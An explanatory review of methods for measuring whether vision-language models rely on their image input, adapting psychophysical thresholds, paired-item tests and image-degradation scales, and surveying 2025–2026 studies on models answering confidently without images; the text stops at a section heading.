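# Measuring when an AI model stops using its evidence: psychophysical threshold methods

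## What does it mean for a model to stop using its evidence?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, such as how faint a light can get before people stop seeing it, or how close two weights can be before people can't tell them apart. Its methods need only a stimulus that the experimenter can vary and a record of the observer's responses, so researchers can also apply them to AI models. With a model, they measure how much an image, a document or a recording can deteriorate before the model's answers no longer depend on it.

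Suppose a tester gives a chest X-ray to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and asks whether the patient has a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The model correctly answers yes. The tester repeats the question with increasingly blurred versions of the image, until the X-ray is a grey smudge that no radiologist could read. The model may well keep answering yes, in the same tone and with the same remarks about the base of the left lung. If so, it stopped using the image at some level of blur, but the wording of its answers may not show which.

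The X-ray is an *input channel*, a separable source of information that the model receives. The width of the blur, in pixels, is the *degradation level*. The model's *prior* is the answer it favours based only on the question and its training. The tester finds the prior from the *no-evidence baseline*, which is the model's behaviour when the image is missing, blank or irrelevant. *Evidence dependence* is how much the answers change when the content of the X-ray changes and everything else stays fixed. The *dependence threshold* is the blur width beyond which evidence dependence is below a *tolerance*, a small amount that the tester sets in advance.

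One channel can substitute for another, which is a reason to test them one at a time. *ModaLens* (2026) studied medical models that read an X-ray together with its written report. The tested model answered 93.1% of 3,199 yes-or-no questions correctly with both the image and the report, 91.3% with only the report, and 84.6% with neither. Exactly 84.6% of the questions had the answer yes, so a model could get that score from a prior alone, by always answering yes.

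### Answering with no image at all

Much of the evidence on this behaviour comes from the crude version of the test, in which the image is absent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that refer to an image, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. They sent the questions without images to models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini series and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models described details 90 to 100% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

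Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage*. A high mirage rate means that a model often fails to detect that an image is missing, which is somewhat different from not using an image that is there. Other papers use the word more broadly. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0% in 14 models, but it counts confident answers to unrelated, blank or noisy images, so its rates are not comparable with the Phantom-0 rates.

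The benchmark experiments in *Mirage* test dependence more directly. Asadi and colleagues left out the images from six widely used benchmarks and kept the prompts the same. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

These ratios somewhat overstate how much accuracy models keep without images, because they include lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. That is about 44%, compared with 61.5% with images, so it kept 71% of its score. But the questions have options A to E, and random guessing among five options would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers the share kept to 57%, which is still high for a test of reading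 microscope images.

Some of the remainder comes from the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without images, it can only have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options, and in how often each finding occurs. This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of vision, but much weaker evidence about whether a larger model uses the X-ray when it has one.

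The score without images also depends on what the tester tells the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image silently. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions in 30 subjects, the model scored higher with silent removal in 23 subjects and lower in 5. They suggest that the model has a conservative mode for open guessing and another mode in which it behaves as though it had an image and uses cues that it otherwise leaves unused. That may be right, but the comparison covers one model and one wording, and an instruction to guess could change a model's answers for more ordinary reasons. Either way, a model's prior depends on the prompt, so the tester has to keep the prompt fixed while varying the channel.

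Later work with other models supports the same conclusion, though results differ greatly between question sets. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six sets of medical image questions. Accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including some newer commercial ones, on 4,751 questions in ten domains, with and without the images. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Averaged over the models, the image added 1 percentage point of accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, 3 points on MicroVQA, and 77 points on DocVQA, where the questions concern the text of scanned documents. When the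 image was missing, the models pointed this out in 43% of the DocVQA cases and almost never on MicroVQA.

Luck also affects these figures. Asadi and colleagues propose filtering benchmarks by whether at least one model answers a question correctly without the image. At least one of the five models did so on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but at least one of five random guessers would have been right on 70%. On open-ended questions, where luck helps little, the models' share was 17.5%. In the replication, GPT-5.5 returned empty text for 79% of the image-free questions and 38% of the questions with images. Its comparison therefore rests on only 805 questions and is weak evidence of how OpenAI's newer models behave.

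In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in four health professions. In the medical examination, the models received the images and got 89.9% of the image questions right, compared with 96.6% of the other questions. In the nursing and pharmacy examinations, the images were absent, and the models got 71.2% of the image questions right, compared with 95.1% of the others. The gap was about 7 points with images and 24 without.

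García-Hidalgo and colleagues avoid the obvious conclusion that the images mattered, because the two conditions come from different examinations and each has only 24 image questions. Even taken at face value, the result is more consistent with the others than it first appears. The questions have four options, so 71.2% is far above the 25% expected from random guessing. A model can lose substantial accuracy when images are missing and still answer most questions correctly.

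### From removal to a threshold

A removal test measures accuracy only with the evidence intact and with it gone. Suppose two models each score 90% with sharp X-rays and 60% with none. One might drop to 60% at the first slight blur, while the other stays near 90% until the image is almost gone, yet both would get the same test result. Many real inputs fall between these extremes, such as shaky photographs, faint scans, and retrieved documents with half of the relevant passage cut off.

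Removing an image can also trigger a response that a useless image does not. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with publicly available weights on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. With no image, Google's Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. When random noise replaced the X-ray, it declined 840 of the 1,852 questions and answered No to the rest. A tester who only removed the image would have missed these No answers and concluded that the model was cautious.

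Psychologists faced a related problem in the nineteenth century. Gustav Fechner, a physicist in Leipzig, wanted to measure sensation, which only the person who has it can observe. His *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) described ways to measure it using only people's responses. In one, an observer lifts two slightly different weights and judges which is heavier. The experimenter repeats this many times with different pairs and counts the correct judgments at each difference in weight.

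The same approach works for a faint light. The experimenter shows it many times at each of several fixed intensities, in mixed order, and records whether the observer reports seeing it. The observer almost never reports the faintest lights and almost always reports the brightest, but at intensities in between, the observer reports the same light on some trials and not on others. The share of trials on which the light is reported therefore rises with intensity, and the experimenter picks a point on that curve as the *sensory threshold*. This is commonly the intensity that the observer reports on half of the trials.

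A threshold experiment suits a system whose internals are hard to interpret, because the tester only has to set the blur of an image and record the answer. A large model consists of billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret, and companies often keep those numbers private. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this problem, since Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions of absent images and descriptions of real ones.

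The analogy is limited because a person in a dark room has little to go on except the light, whereas a model can also use the many hints in the question, so its score without evidence can be well above chance. The thresholds also measure different things. Fechner's observers reported whether they noticed something, but a dependence threshold measures whether the evidence affects the answer. A model might well register what is in an image and still answer from its prior.

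Psychophysics offers three main tools here:

- A *psychometric function* is a curve that the tester fits to the responses, giving the probability of a response at each degradation level.
- An *adaptive staircase* picks the level of each trial from the earlier responses, so that most trials fall near the threshold.
- *Signal detection theory* separates how well an observer tells trials with a signal from trials without one (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes (the *criterion*).

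### Three events that are easy to confuse

As the X-ray gets blurrier, accuracy can fall, the answer can switch to the prior, and the output can stop depending on the image. These changes can happen at different levels of blur, and some can happen without the others. In an invented example, 90% of the patients in a test set have an effusion, and a model says yes with the following probabilities.

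| Image | Yes, patients with effusion | Yes, patients without | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Moderate blur | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 81.5% |
| Heavy blur | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 74% |
| No image | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 74% |

The difference between the two groups of patients is a simple measure of evidence dependence, and it falls from 0.80 with sharp images to 0 with no image. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 74%, because most patients have an effusion and the model's prior favors yes. The model therefore keeps 82% of its accuracy with no image, slightly more than the average that Asadi and colleagues reported, even though it relies heavily on the image when it is sharp. It switches to the prior for some patients before others. At moderate blur, it already gives the yes that the question alone suggests for half of the patients without an effusion,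 while the image still makes a difference overall.

Lotfinia and colleagues found real systems in which these events do not happen together. They kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either matched or differed from the original on the finding in question. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered Yes every time, so its output did not depend on the image. Ignoring the image need not lower accuracy. On 452 of their questions the finding was always present, and a language model that received no image scored 91.8% on them.

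Mistral-Small-4-119B, by contrast, changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding differed between the old and new X-rays, and 13.6% when it was the same. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between calls. If they are not, the answers depend on the image, but in a way that has almost nothing to do with the finding. A tester would then conclude that the model uses its evidence if they looked for any change in the output, but that it does not if they looked at accuracy.

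Accuracy can also fall without the model returning to its prior. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes to 30.5% of the finding questions when it had no image. When shown the noise picture, it answered No to all of them. It therefore missed every question whose correct answer was Yes, but it had not reverted to the answers it gave from the question alone.

The switch to the prior is the hardest of these events to establish from a single answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the word "mirage" to answers that a model gives with the image present, and assigns the label by comparing the model's answer with the image to its answer without one. This comparison is only a proxy, because the two answers can agree either because the model ignored the X-ray or because it read the X-ray correctly and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. If the patient has an effusion, the model answers yes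 in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs to ask the same question about a second X-ray, from a patient without an effusion.

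## Which measurement shows that an answer depends on the input?

When a test has only one image for each question, some correct answers come from the model's prior rather than the image. *CounterCount* (2026) compared pictures of familiar subjects with copies edited to have an unusual number of some part. Across 16 vision-language models, accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, where most wrong answers gave the usual count. People answered almost perfectly.

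Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found the same failure by comparing answers within pairs of pictures. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, 197 ordinary pictures and an edited copy of each, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The model gave the right count for 138 of the ordinary pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 ordinary pictures, it gave the same count for the edited copy. A tester who used only the ordinary pictures would have recorded 70% accuracy.

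A model can also answer incorrectly while using its input, so low accuracy doesn't show that it ignored the input. For example, a model that mistakes a blood vessel for a crack in a bone gives a wrong answer because of what is in the image.

### Two images and one question

The simplest way to measure dependence is to use paired items, which share a question but need opposite answers. For the question "Is there a fracture?", each pair has one X-ray with a fracture and one without. The tester degrades both to the same level x and computes the evidence dependence D:

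D(x) = P(yes, given a fracture, at level x) − P(yes, given no fracture, at level x)

Suppose that at some blur width a model answers yes for 70% of the images with a fracture and 62% of those without. Its answers are correct for 70% of the first group and 38% of the second, so its accuracy is 54% and its dependence is 8 percentage points. A model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50% and a dependence of zero.

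When both groups are the same size, accuracy is always 50% plus half of the dependence, so either number can be calculated from the other. This isn't possible when the groups are unequal, as in the effusion example. If 90% of the images showed a fracture, the first model would score 66.8% accuracy and the model that always says yes would score 90%.

The pairs have to share a question because differences in the question's wording can also indicate which images show a fracture. If the fracture images came with questions about a fall and the others with questions about a routine check-up, a model could answer correctly without using the images.

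D is an average, so it can miss dependence in individual pairs. It equals the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both answers reversed. A D of 8 points could mean 8% right and none reversed, or 30% right and 22% reversed. In the second case, the model answers differently for the two images in more than half of the pairs. Much of that could be chance, since a model that answered at random with the same yes rates would get 26.6% right and 18.6% reversed. The tester can measure how much is chance by sending the same image several times.

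Two audits of medical models, *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), make a similar split when they swap the original image for another. The benefit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the original image, and the harm rate is the share it gets right only with the replacement. The change in accuracy is the benefit rate minus the harm rate, so it can be zero even when many answers change.

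For questions with more than two possible answers, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, built 687 pairs in which a small change to the picture changes the correct answer. They report the share of pairs in which the model got both answers right. They also report a *collapse rate*, which is the share of pairs with at least one right answer in which the model gave the same answer to both pictures. GPT-4o got both answers right in 23.3% of pairs and had a collapse rate of 50.6%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 78.6% and 5.8%.

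Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of the 24 models, 2.9%, but got only 41.6% of the pairs right. Many of its wrong answers may have depended on the images, but random guessing among several options would also keep the collapse rate low. So would an empty reply to one of the images, because the formula does not count that as a repeat.

The two images also need separate conversations. When Zhu and colleagues showed the edited image in the same conversation as the original, the share of pairs that Qwen3.6-Plus got right fell from 80.2% to 49.3%.

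### Comparing answers with and without the image

Good pairs take a lot of work to make, so many studies, including the one by Asadi and colleagues, instead compare a model's output when it is given the image with its output when it is given none. But an image can change the output even if the output doesn't depend on what the image shows.

Two invented models are asked whether there is a fracture in each of a set of blurred X-rays, half of which have one. Model A, the one above, answers yes for 70% of the images with a fracture and 62% of those without, and 66% of the time when it gets no image. Model B answers yes 90% of the time with no image and 66% of the time with a blurred image, whether or not there is a fracture. Model B's answers therefore depend on whether it gets a blurred image, but not on what the image shows.

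| Measure | What the tester computes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired dependence | Yes rate with a fracture minus yes rate without | 8 points | 0 |
| Accuracy above baseline | Accuracy with the image minus accuracy with none | 4 points | 0 |
| Agreement | Share of answers that are the same with and without the image | At most 96% | At most 76% |
| Log-odds shift | ln(p(yes)/p(no)) with the image minus the same without | +0.18 or −0.17 | −1.53 |
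| Gain for the correct answer | Average of ln p(correct) with the image minus ln p(correct) without | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Divergence | Sum of p·log₂(p/q) over the answers, with p for the image and q for no image | 0.005 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Mutual information | Uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty left once the fracture status is known | 0.005 bits | 0 |

Four of these measures make Model B look more dependent on its image than Model A. Accuracy above the baseline ranks the two models correctly, but only because the set is balanced. If 90% of the patients had a fracture, Model B's accuracy would fall from 82% to 63% when it received the images, and a tester could easily mistake the 19-point drop for an effect of what the images show.

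Some papers report the ratio of the two accuracies instead. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects this ratio for lucky guesses, as in the MicroVQA example above, by first subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both scores. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the correction lowered the ratio from 0.83 to 0.27 on the BLINK benchmark and from 0.85 to 0.66 on MathVerse.

Invalid answers can also distort the comparison. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 48 pairs of pictures in which a claim such as "the cup is left of the bowl" is true of one picture and false of the other. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, but an NVIDIA model scored 24.2% because replies in the wrong format counted as errors. A text hint that only restated the claim raised its score by 19.5 points, and a hint with the two objects swapped raised it by 16.5 points.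 Most of the gain therefore came from having a hint at all, and Ma and colleagues attribute part of it to fewer invalid replies.

*Mirage Probes* labels each answer given with an image by comparing it with the model's response without the image. The answer is "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer both times in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts), though this agreement can also come from reading the image correctly. It is "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expresses uncertainty or says that it cannot answer. It is "ambiguous" if the model gives a mirage without the image but a different response with it.

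The non-mirage label depends only on what the model does without an image. A model that declines to answer whenever the image is missing, but ignores the image whenever it is present, would always get this label. Ahmed and colleagues note that the scheme lacks a wrong-image condition, the comparison that would reveal such a model.

The same paper introduces the *Prior Harnessing Index* (PHI), which measures how much the text of a question helps a model towards the correct answer:

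PHI = log p(correct answer, given the question) − log p(correct answer, given a null prompt)

The null prompt is "What is the answer?". For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. If the logarithms are natural, 1.20 means the question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. Format may explain some of the gap between the sets, because the model can tell from a multiple-choice question, but not from the null prompt, that the answer is a letter.

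Neither term of the PHI involves an image, so the index measures the strength of the prior. The index is useful for choosing questions, but it can't show whether a model uses the image. A model could have a high PHI and still follow the image whenever it conflicts with the prior.

### Measures built on probabilities

A tester can turn the PHI into a measure of the image's effect by calculating how much the image raises the correct answer's log-probability compared with the question alone. This is essentially the *visual information gain* in *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), which averages it over the words of the answer. In the table, it is five times as high for Model B as for Model A. Model B is overconfident without an image, and its confident errors give the correct answer a very low log-probability, so any image that makes the model less sure raises the average.

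An advantage of the log-odds between two candidate answers is that they can change before the answer does. Measuring their shift from the no-image value has the same flaw as the other measures, but Zhou and colleagues compare the two images of a pair, so any preference the model has with both images cancels out. By that method, Model A has a difference of 0.36 and Model B has zero. This is probably the best alternative to the difference in yes rates, but it requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and a shift in log-odds may be too small to ever change an answer.

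Divergence compares whole output distributions. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the formula in the table) between a model's outputs with and without the image. This divergence captures changes that don't show up in a single probability, but a large value can have several causes. The paper points out that a model also scores high if it answers with the image and truthfully declines to answer without it.

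Mutual information is the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *MIRL* (2026) estimates it for each word of a description as the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) without the image minus the entropy with it. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) explains why this subtraction can fail. If a model is 90% sure of yes without the image and 90% sure of no with it, the image has reversed the answer, but the entropy is the same, so the difference is zero. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 2.5 bits. The difference is negative when an image makes an overconfident model less sure.

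A tester can avoid this by computing the mutual information between the answer and the fracture status across many pairs, as in the last row of the table. The result is correctly zero for Model B. But mutual information has no sign, so a model that reverses every answer scores as well as one that gets every answer right. It also shrinks roughly with the square of the dependence, D, so halving D from 8 points to 4 reduces it to about a quarter. This makes a tolerance in bits hard to interpret.

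Researchers also measure information inside the model. *GeoPID* (2026) estimated how much one part of InternVL3-8B's internal representation reveals about the answer. The value was 0.415 with the right image, 0.032 with another image from the same question category, and 0.027 with one from a different category. The same-category image is a good control because it shows that the specific image matters. However, information inside a model may not affect its answer. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the count from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's intermediate layers. In about half of the cases where the model gave the usual count, a classifier gave the true count a probability above 50%.

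### Accuracy on damaged images

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, damaged the images in three benchmarks and tested seven open models. One of the benchmarks, POPE, asks whether a named object is in an image, and about half of the correct answers are yes. On POPE, accuracy was 94 to 98% with intact images, 85 to 89% with half of the image blacked out, and 76 to 81% with three quarters blacked out. They also mixed the images with random noise, which they call blur, and accuracy at the 75% setting was 54 to 75%. With no image, it was 50 to 57%.

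Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is insensitive to severe damage and overstates how much the models use fine visual detail. Accuracy may overstate this, but these figures are weak evidence that it does, because blacking out half of a picture often leaves the object in view, and a model that still finds it is using the image. Their detailed results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", are enough to compute the difference in yes rates.

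| Picture | Yes, object present | Yes, object absent | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92% | 4% | 88 points | 94% |
| Half black | 78% | 1% | 77 points | 88% |
| Three quarters black | 61% | 5% | 56 points | 78% |
| 75% noise | 53% | 6% | 47 points | 74% |
| "No image" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

The gap is still 47 points under heavy noise. Some of it could come from the questions, because the present and absent objects are different and some objects are more common than others. The last row may not rule this out, because its "no image" condition was an all-black picture. Answering no for every object is correct for such a picture, so the row may not show the model's prior.

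Another of their experiments is closer to a paired test. They used an image generator to replace the object in 117 pictures, which changes the correct answer from yes to no. LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to 97% of the originals and 63% of the edited pictures, and this drop of about 34 points measures how much its answers depend on the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B's yes answers fell from 93% to 27%, or about 66 points. The two models' accuracies on intact POPE pictures were 94% and 95%, which barely reflects this large difference in dependence.

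### Consistency across views

A model can give the same answer from several camera angles without understanding the scene. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) tested for this by asking models for the distance in metres between two marked regions. It used 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of regions, each seen from 2 to 10 viewpoints. Several models repeated the same few distances from view to view and were often far off. Qwen2-VL-7B gave its most common distance in 40% of its answers, and its average error was 6.4 metres.

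The *Evidence Sensitivity Score* multiplies a model's average error by the share of its answers that take the most common value. Despite the name, a lower score is better. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 2.58, while ZoeDepth, a system built to estimate depth, scored 0.046.

This score does not isolate how much an answer depends on the input. The average errors of the two systems differ by a factor of only 1.4, and the rest of the 57-fold gap comes from how often they repeat a value. A language model that rounds to whole metres will repeat values much more often than a system that outputs decimals. A program that ignored the image and picked distances at random could have an average error of 10 metres and give its most common value 1% of the time. It would score 0.1, better than every vision-language model in the paper's table.

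Bhat and Yamasaki call the score heuristic and also report its parts separately. The design is a more serious limitation because the true distance stays the same across the views. A correct model and a model with one fixed guess should therefore both give constant answers, and only the error distinguishes them. If the tester moved one of the objects by a known distance, the correct answer would change, and the tester could check whether the model's estimate changed to match.

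### Content, presence and quality

Real models can behave like Model B. In the test by Lan and colleagues that allowed "unknown" as an answer, Gemma-3-12B answered yes to 36% of the questions about an all-black picture, whether or not the original picture contained the object. Under heavy noise, it answered "unknown" to 78% of the questions and yes to the rest. The noise changed its default answer, but its yes or no answers did not depend on what the original picture showed in either condition.

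Qwen3-VL-32B also chose "unknown" for most of the noisy pictures, and its accuracy was 15%, close to Gemma's 13%. However, of the questions it answered, it answered "yes" to 68% of those with the object present and 4% of those with it absent. Each model answered only about 60 questions, and how to count abstentions is a separate problem, but the two models clearly used the noisy pictures differently.

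A tester can report the two effects separately. The content effect is the difference in yes rates between the two images of a pair. The presence effect is the average yes rate for those images minus the yes rate with no image. Model A has a content effect of 8 points and no presence effect, while Model B has no content effect and a presence effect of −24 points. The presence effect includes any response to image quality, so it can change with the degradation level.

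Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tried to separate the effect of an image's content from the effect of its presence in 13 models that label text. Each of 200 sentences contained a phrase with a literal and a figurative meaning, and the models had to judge from the sentence alone which meaning was used. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human labels stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all conditions, so these changes were not visible in overall agreement.

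In Omar and colleagues' results, the content of the pictures seems to have had a modest effect on the labels, in the wrong direction. The two pictures led to different labels in 17.1% of cases, and in 63% of those the label moved away from the meaning shown. If content had no effect, the split should be near even. Their conclusion that the presence of a picture affects the labels but its content does not is therefore slightly too simple. A tester who counted only the labels that each picture changed would miss the effect of content.

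Presence effects can also look like good use of evidence. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studied models that crop parts of an image while they reason. Even an irrelevant crop moved the models towards the correct answer, so the paper subtracts that shift from the shift with the real crop. In other tasks, the improvement comes from the input's content. *Beyond Words Alone* (2026) studied translation aided by pictures. Compared with text alone, a random picture lowered the quality score by 0.05 on average, while the right picture raised it by 0.30 and 0.23 on two of the three types of text.

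*Evidence-RL* (2026) distinguishes dependence on the image in general from dependence on the part that supports the answer, and a content effect may reflect only the first. If the tester swaps one patient's X-ray for another's, the patient's age, the position of the arm and the make of the scanner may change along with the fracture. Editing only the fracture avoids this but can leave traces in the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for these traces by also passing images through the editing software without removing anything. Removing an object shifted the models' predictions more than this did, so the traces could not explain the whole effect.

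## How should an input be degraded, and what should it be compared with?

A paired test measures evidence dependence at degradation level x, so the result means little unless x is a sensible scale. Each level should remove a little more of the content that the question is about, in units that another tester can reproduce, and the last level must leave none of it. No level should add a clue that the original input didn't contain.

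It is hard to judge by eye whether degrading an input has removed its content. Urbanski and Peters (2025), in *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, blurred page images of 720 exam questions until people could hardly read the text. At the heaviest blur, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) still did about as well as two smaller models did on sharp pages. The questions were on the blurred pages, so Gemini must have read a good part of them.

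A safer check is to write a program that finds the answer in the image, and run it at every level of damage to see where it fails. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision-language models as drivers in a simulator, used such a program on undamaged road images. The program estimated the gap to the vehicle ahead with an average error of 9 centimetres, so the models' mistakes didn't come from missing information. If a program like this succeeds on a damaged image, some of the information must be left, though a failure wouldn't prove that the information is gone.

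### Blur, noise, contrast and masking

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings and is measured by the width of that average in pixels. It removes fine detail first. A hairline fracture disappears at a width that leaves a large effusion clearly visible, so the same blur can be severe for one question and mild for another. Even extreme blur preserves a picture's average brightness, which may differ between X-rays with and without the finding.

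Adding noise changes each pixel by a random amount. This hides faint differences and small details, but large shapes remain visible because the random amounts average out across them. Lan and colleagues mixed the picture with noise instead of adding noise to it. At their 75% setting, each pixel was one quarter picture and three quarters noise, which also cut the picture's contrast to a quarter. Mixing has the advantage that the 100% setting contains none of the picture.

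Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the same grey. This loses little information at first, because a program could scale the differences back up. Information is lost when different shades round to the same value. An ordinary image has 256 shades per colour, and at 1% contrast only about three remain.

Masking removes one region completely and leaves the rest sharp, so its effect depends on where the evidence is. Lan and colleagues blacked out the top half of each picture, then the bottom-left quarter as well, then the whole picture. An object in the bottom-right corner was therefore intact until the last level. Covering small squares in a random order, drawn separately for each picture, would avoid always leaving the same corner until last.

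Many benchmarks replace these units with numbered levels. Level 5 of blur and level 5 of noise are the fifth entries on two separate lists of settings, so there is no reason to expect them to remove the same amount of information. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 42 kinds of corruption at low, middle and high severity. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, high-severity darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 points. Low-severity glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels like frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points.

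Accuracy loss also doesn't provide a common unit for comparing degradations. Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity, even though it removes no information.

Saxena and colleagues also divide the accuracy lost to corruption by the accuracy gained from the images. On MMBench, the images raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 48.2 points, and the worst corruption lowered it by 26.3 points, or 55% of the gain. On MMMU-Pro, the images added only 7.1 points, so a loss of 7.4 points was 104% of the gain. This ratio is useful for comparing question sets, but unreliable when the gain is small. Averaged over all the corruptions, the model did slightly better on corrupted MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones, probably by chance.

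Some of these improvements may not be due to chance. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found across 13 models that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities of the answer options less reliable. Accuracy may therefore not fall at every level of a scale, even if each level removes more information than the last.

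### Blur at the size the model receives

Most vision-language models resize a picture before they process it. If a tester applies a 6-pixel-wide blur to a picture 2,000 pixels wide, and the model shrinks the picture to 336 pixels wide, the blur becomes about 1 pixel wide. Shrinking discards fine detail anyway, so the small copies of the sharp and blurred pictures are nearly the same. Shrinking also weakens added noise, because each pixel of the small copy averages about 35 pixels of the original.

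*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) shows that the measured effect of a picture's clarity can depend on whether the picture is degraded before or after it is resized. The study gave 11 open models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and recorded whether each answer matched the picture or the prior expectation. It then estimated a weight for the picture's clarity, allowing for the strength of the prior. Three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. Degrading the full-size pictures gave these models clarity weights of 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01. Applying the same blur and noise after shrinking gave weights of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33.

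With a weight of 0.31, a blur 8 pixels wide would reduce the image's share of wins from 75% to about 45%, compared with about 70% for a weight of 0.06. A tester who blurred the full-size pictures would have concluded that clarity hardly mattered to these models and placed any threshold much too high. Llama-3.2, which cuts pictures into tiles, and Emu3, which limits the number of pixels, showed the same pattern.

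Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating degradation in pixels of the model's input, which seems clearly right, but few other results in this area are reported this way. Urbanski and Peters give blur in pixels of a page 3,300 pixels high. Lan and colleagues added noise before the models' preprocessing, so some models may have received cleaner pictures than the 75% setting suggests. If a commercial model's resizing is unknown, a tester can at least shrink the pictures below any published size limit before degrading them.

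### Damaging the part that matters

Degrading a whole picture treats all of it as evidence. Vankadaru and DuTell also used a segmentation program to outline the object that contradicts the prior, then damaged either that object, everything except that object, or a region of equal area elsewhere. They measured the change in the log-odds of the answer supported by the image against the answer supported by the prior.

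Blurring only the object lowered the log-odds by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. In ten of the 11 models, removing the object's colour lowered the log-odds by 0.27 to 0.57 more than removing colour from the rest of the picture. Removing colour from an equal area elsewhere changed them by at most 0.13. In the reverse experiment, restoring only the object in a heavily blurred picture raised the image's share of wins by 10 to 35 points in the nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference.

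They also checked whether the editing itself affected the result. Cutting the object out and pasting it back at its original size did not change the log-odds, but pasting it back at half size lowered them by 0.60 to 1.08 in the four models tested.

The share of the picture covered is a poor unit for masking, because covering 10% can remove all of the evidence or none of it. When one object decides the answer, the share of that object covered is a better unit. But on ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions, removing the colour from the object affected three LLaVA models about as much as removing it from everything else. For a question about a whole scene, or about how two things relate, there may be no small region to damage.

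### Passages, documents and sound

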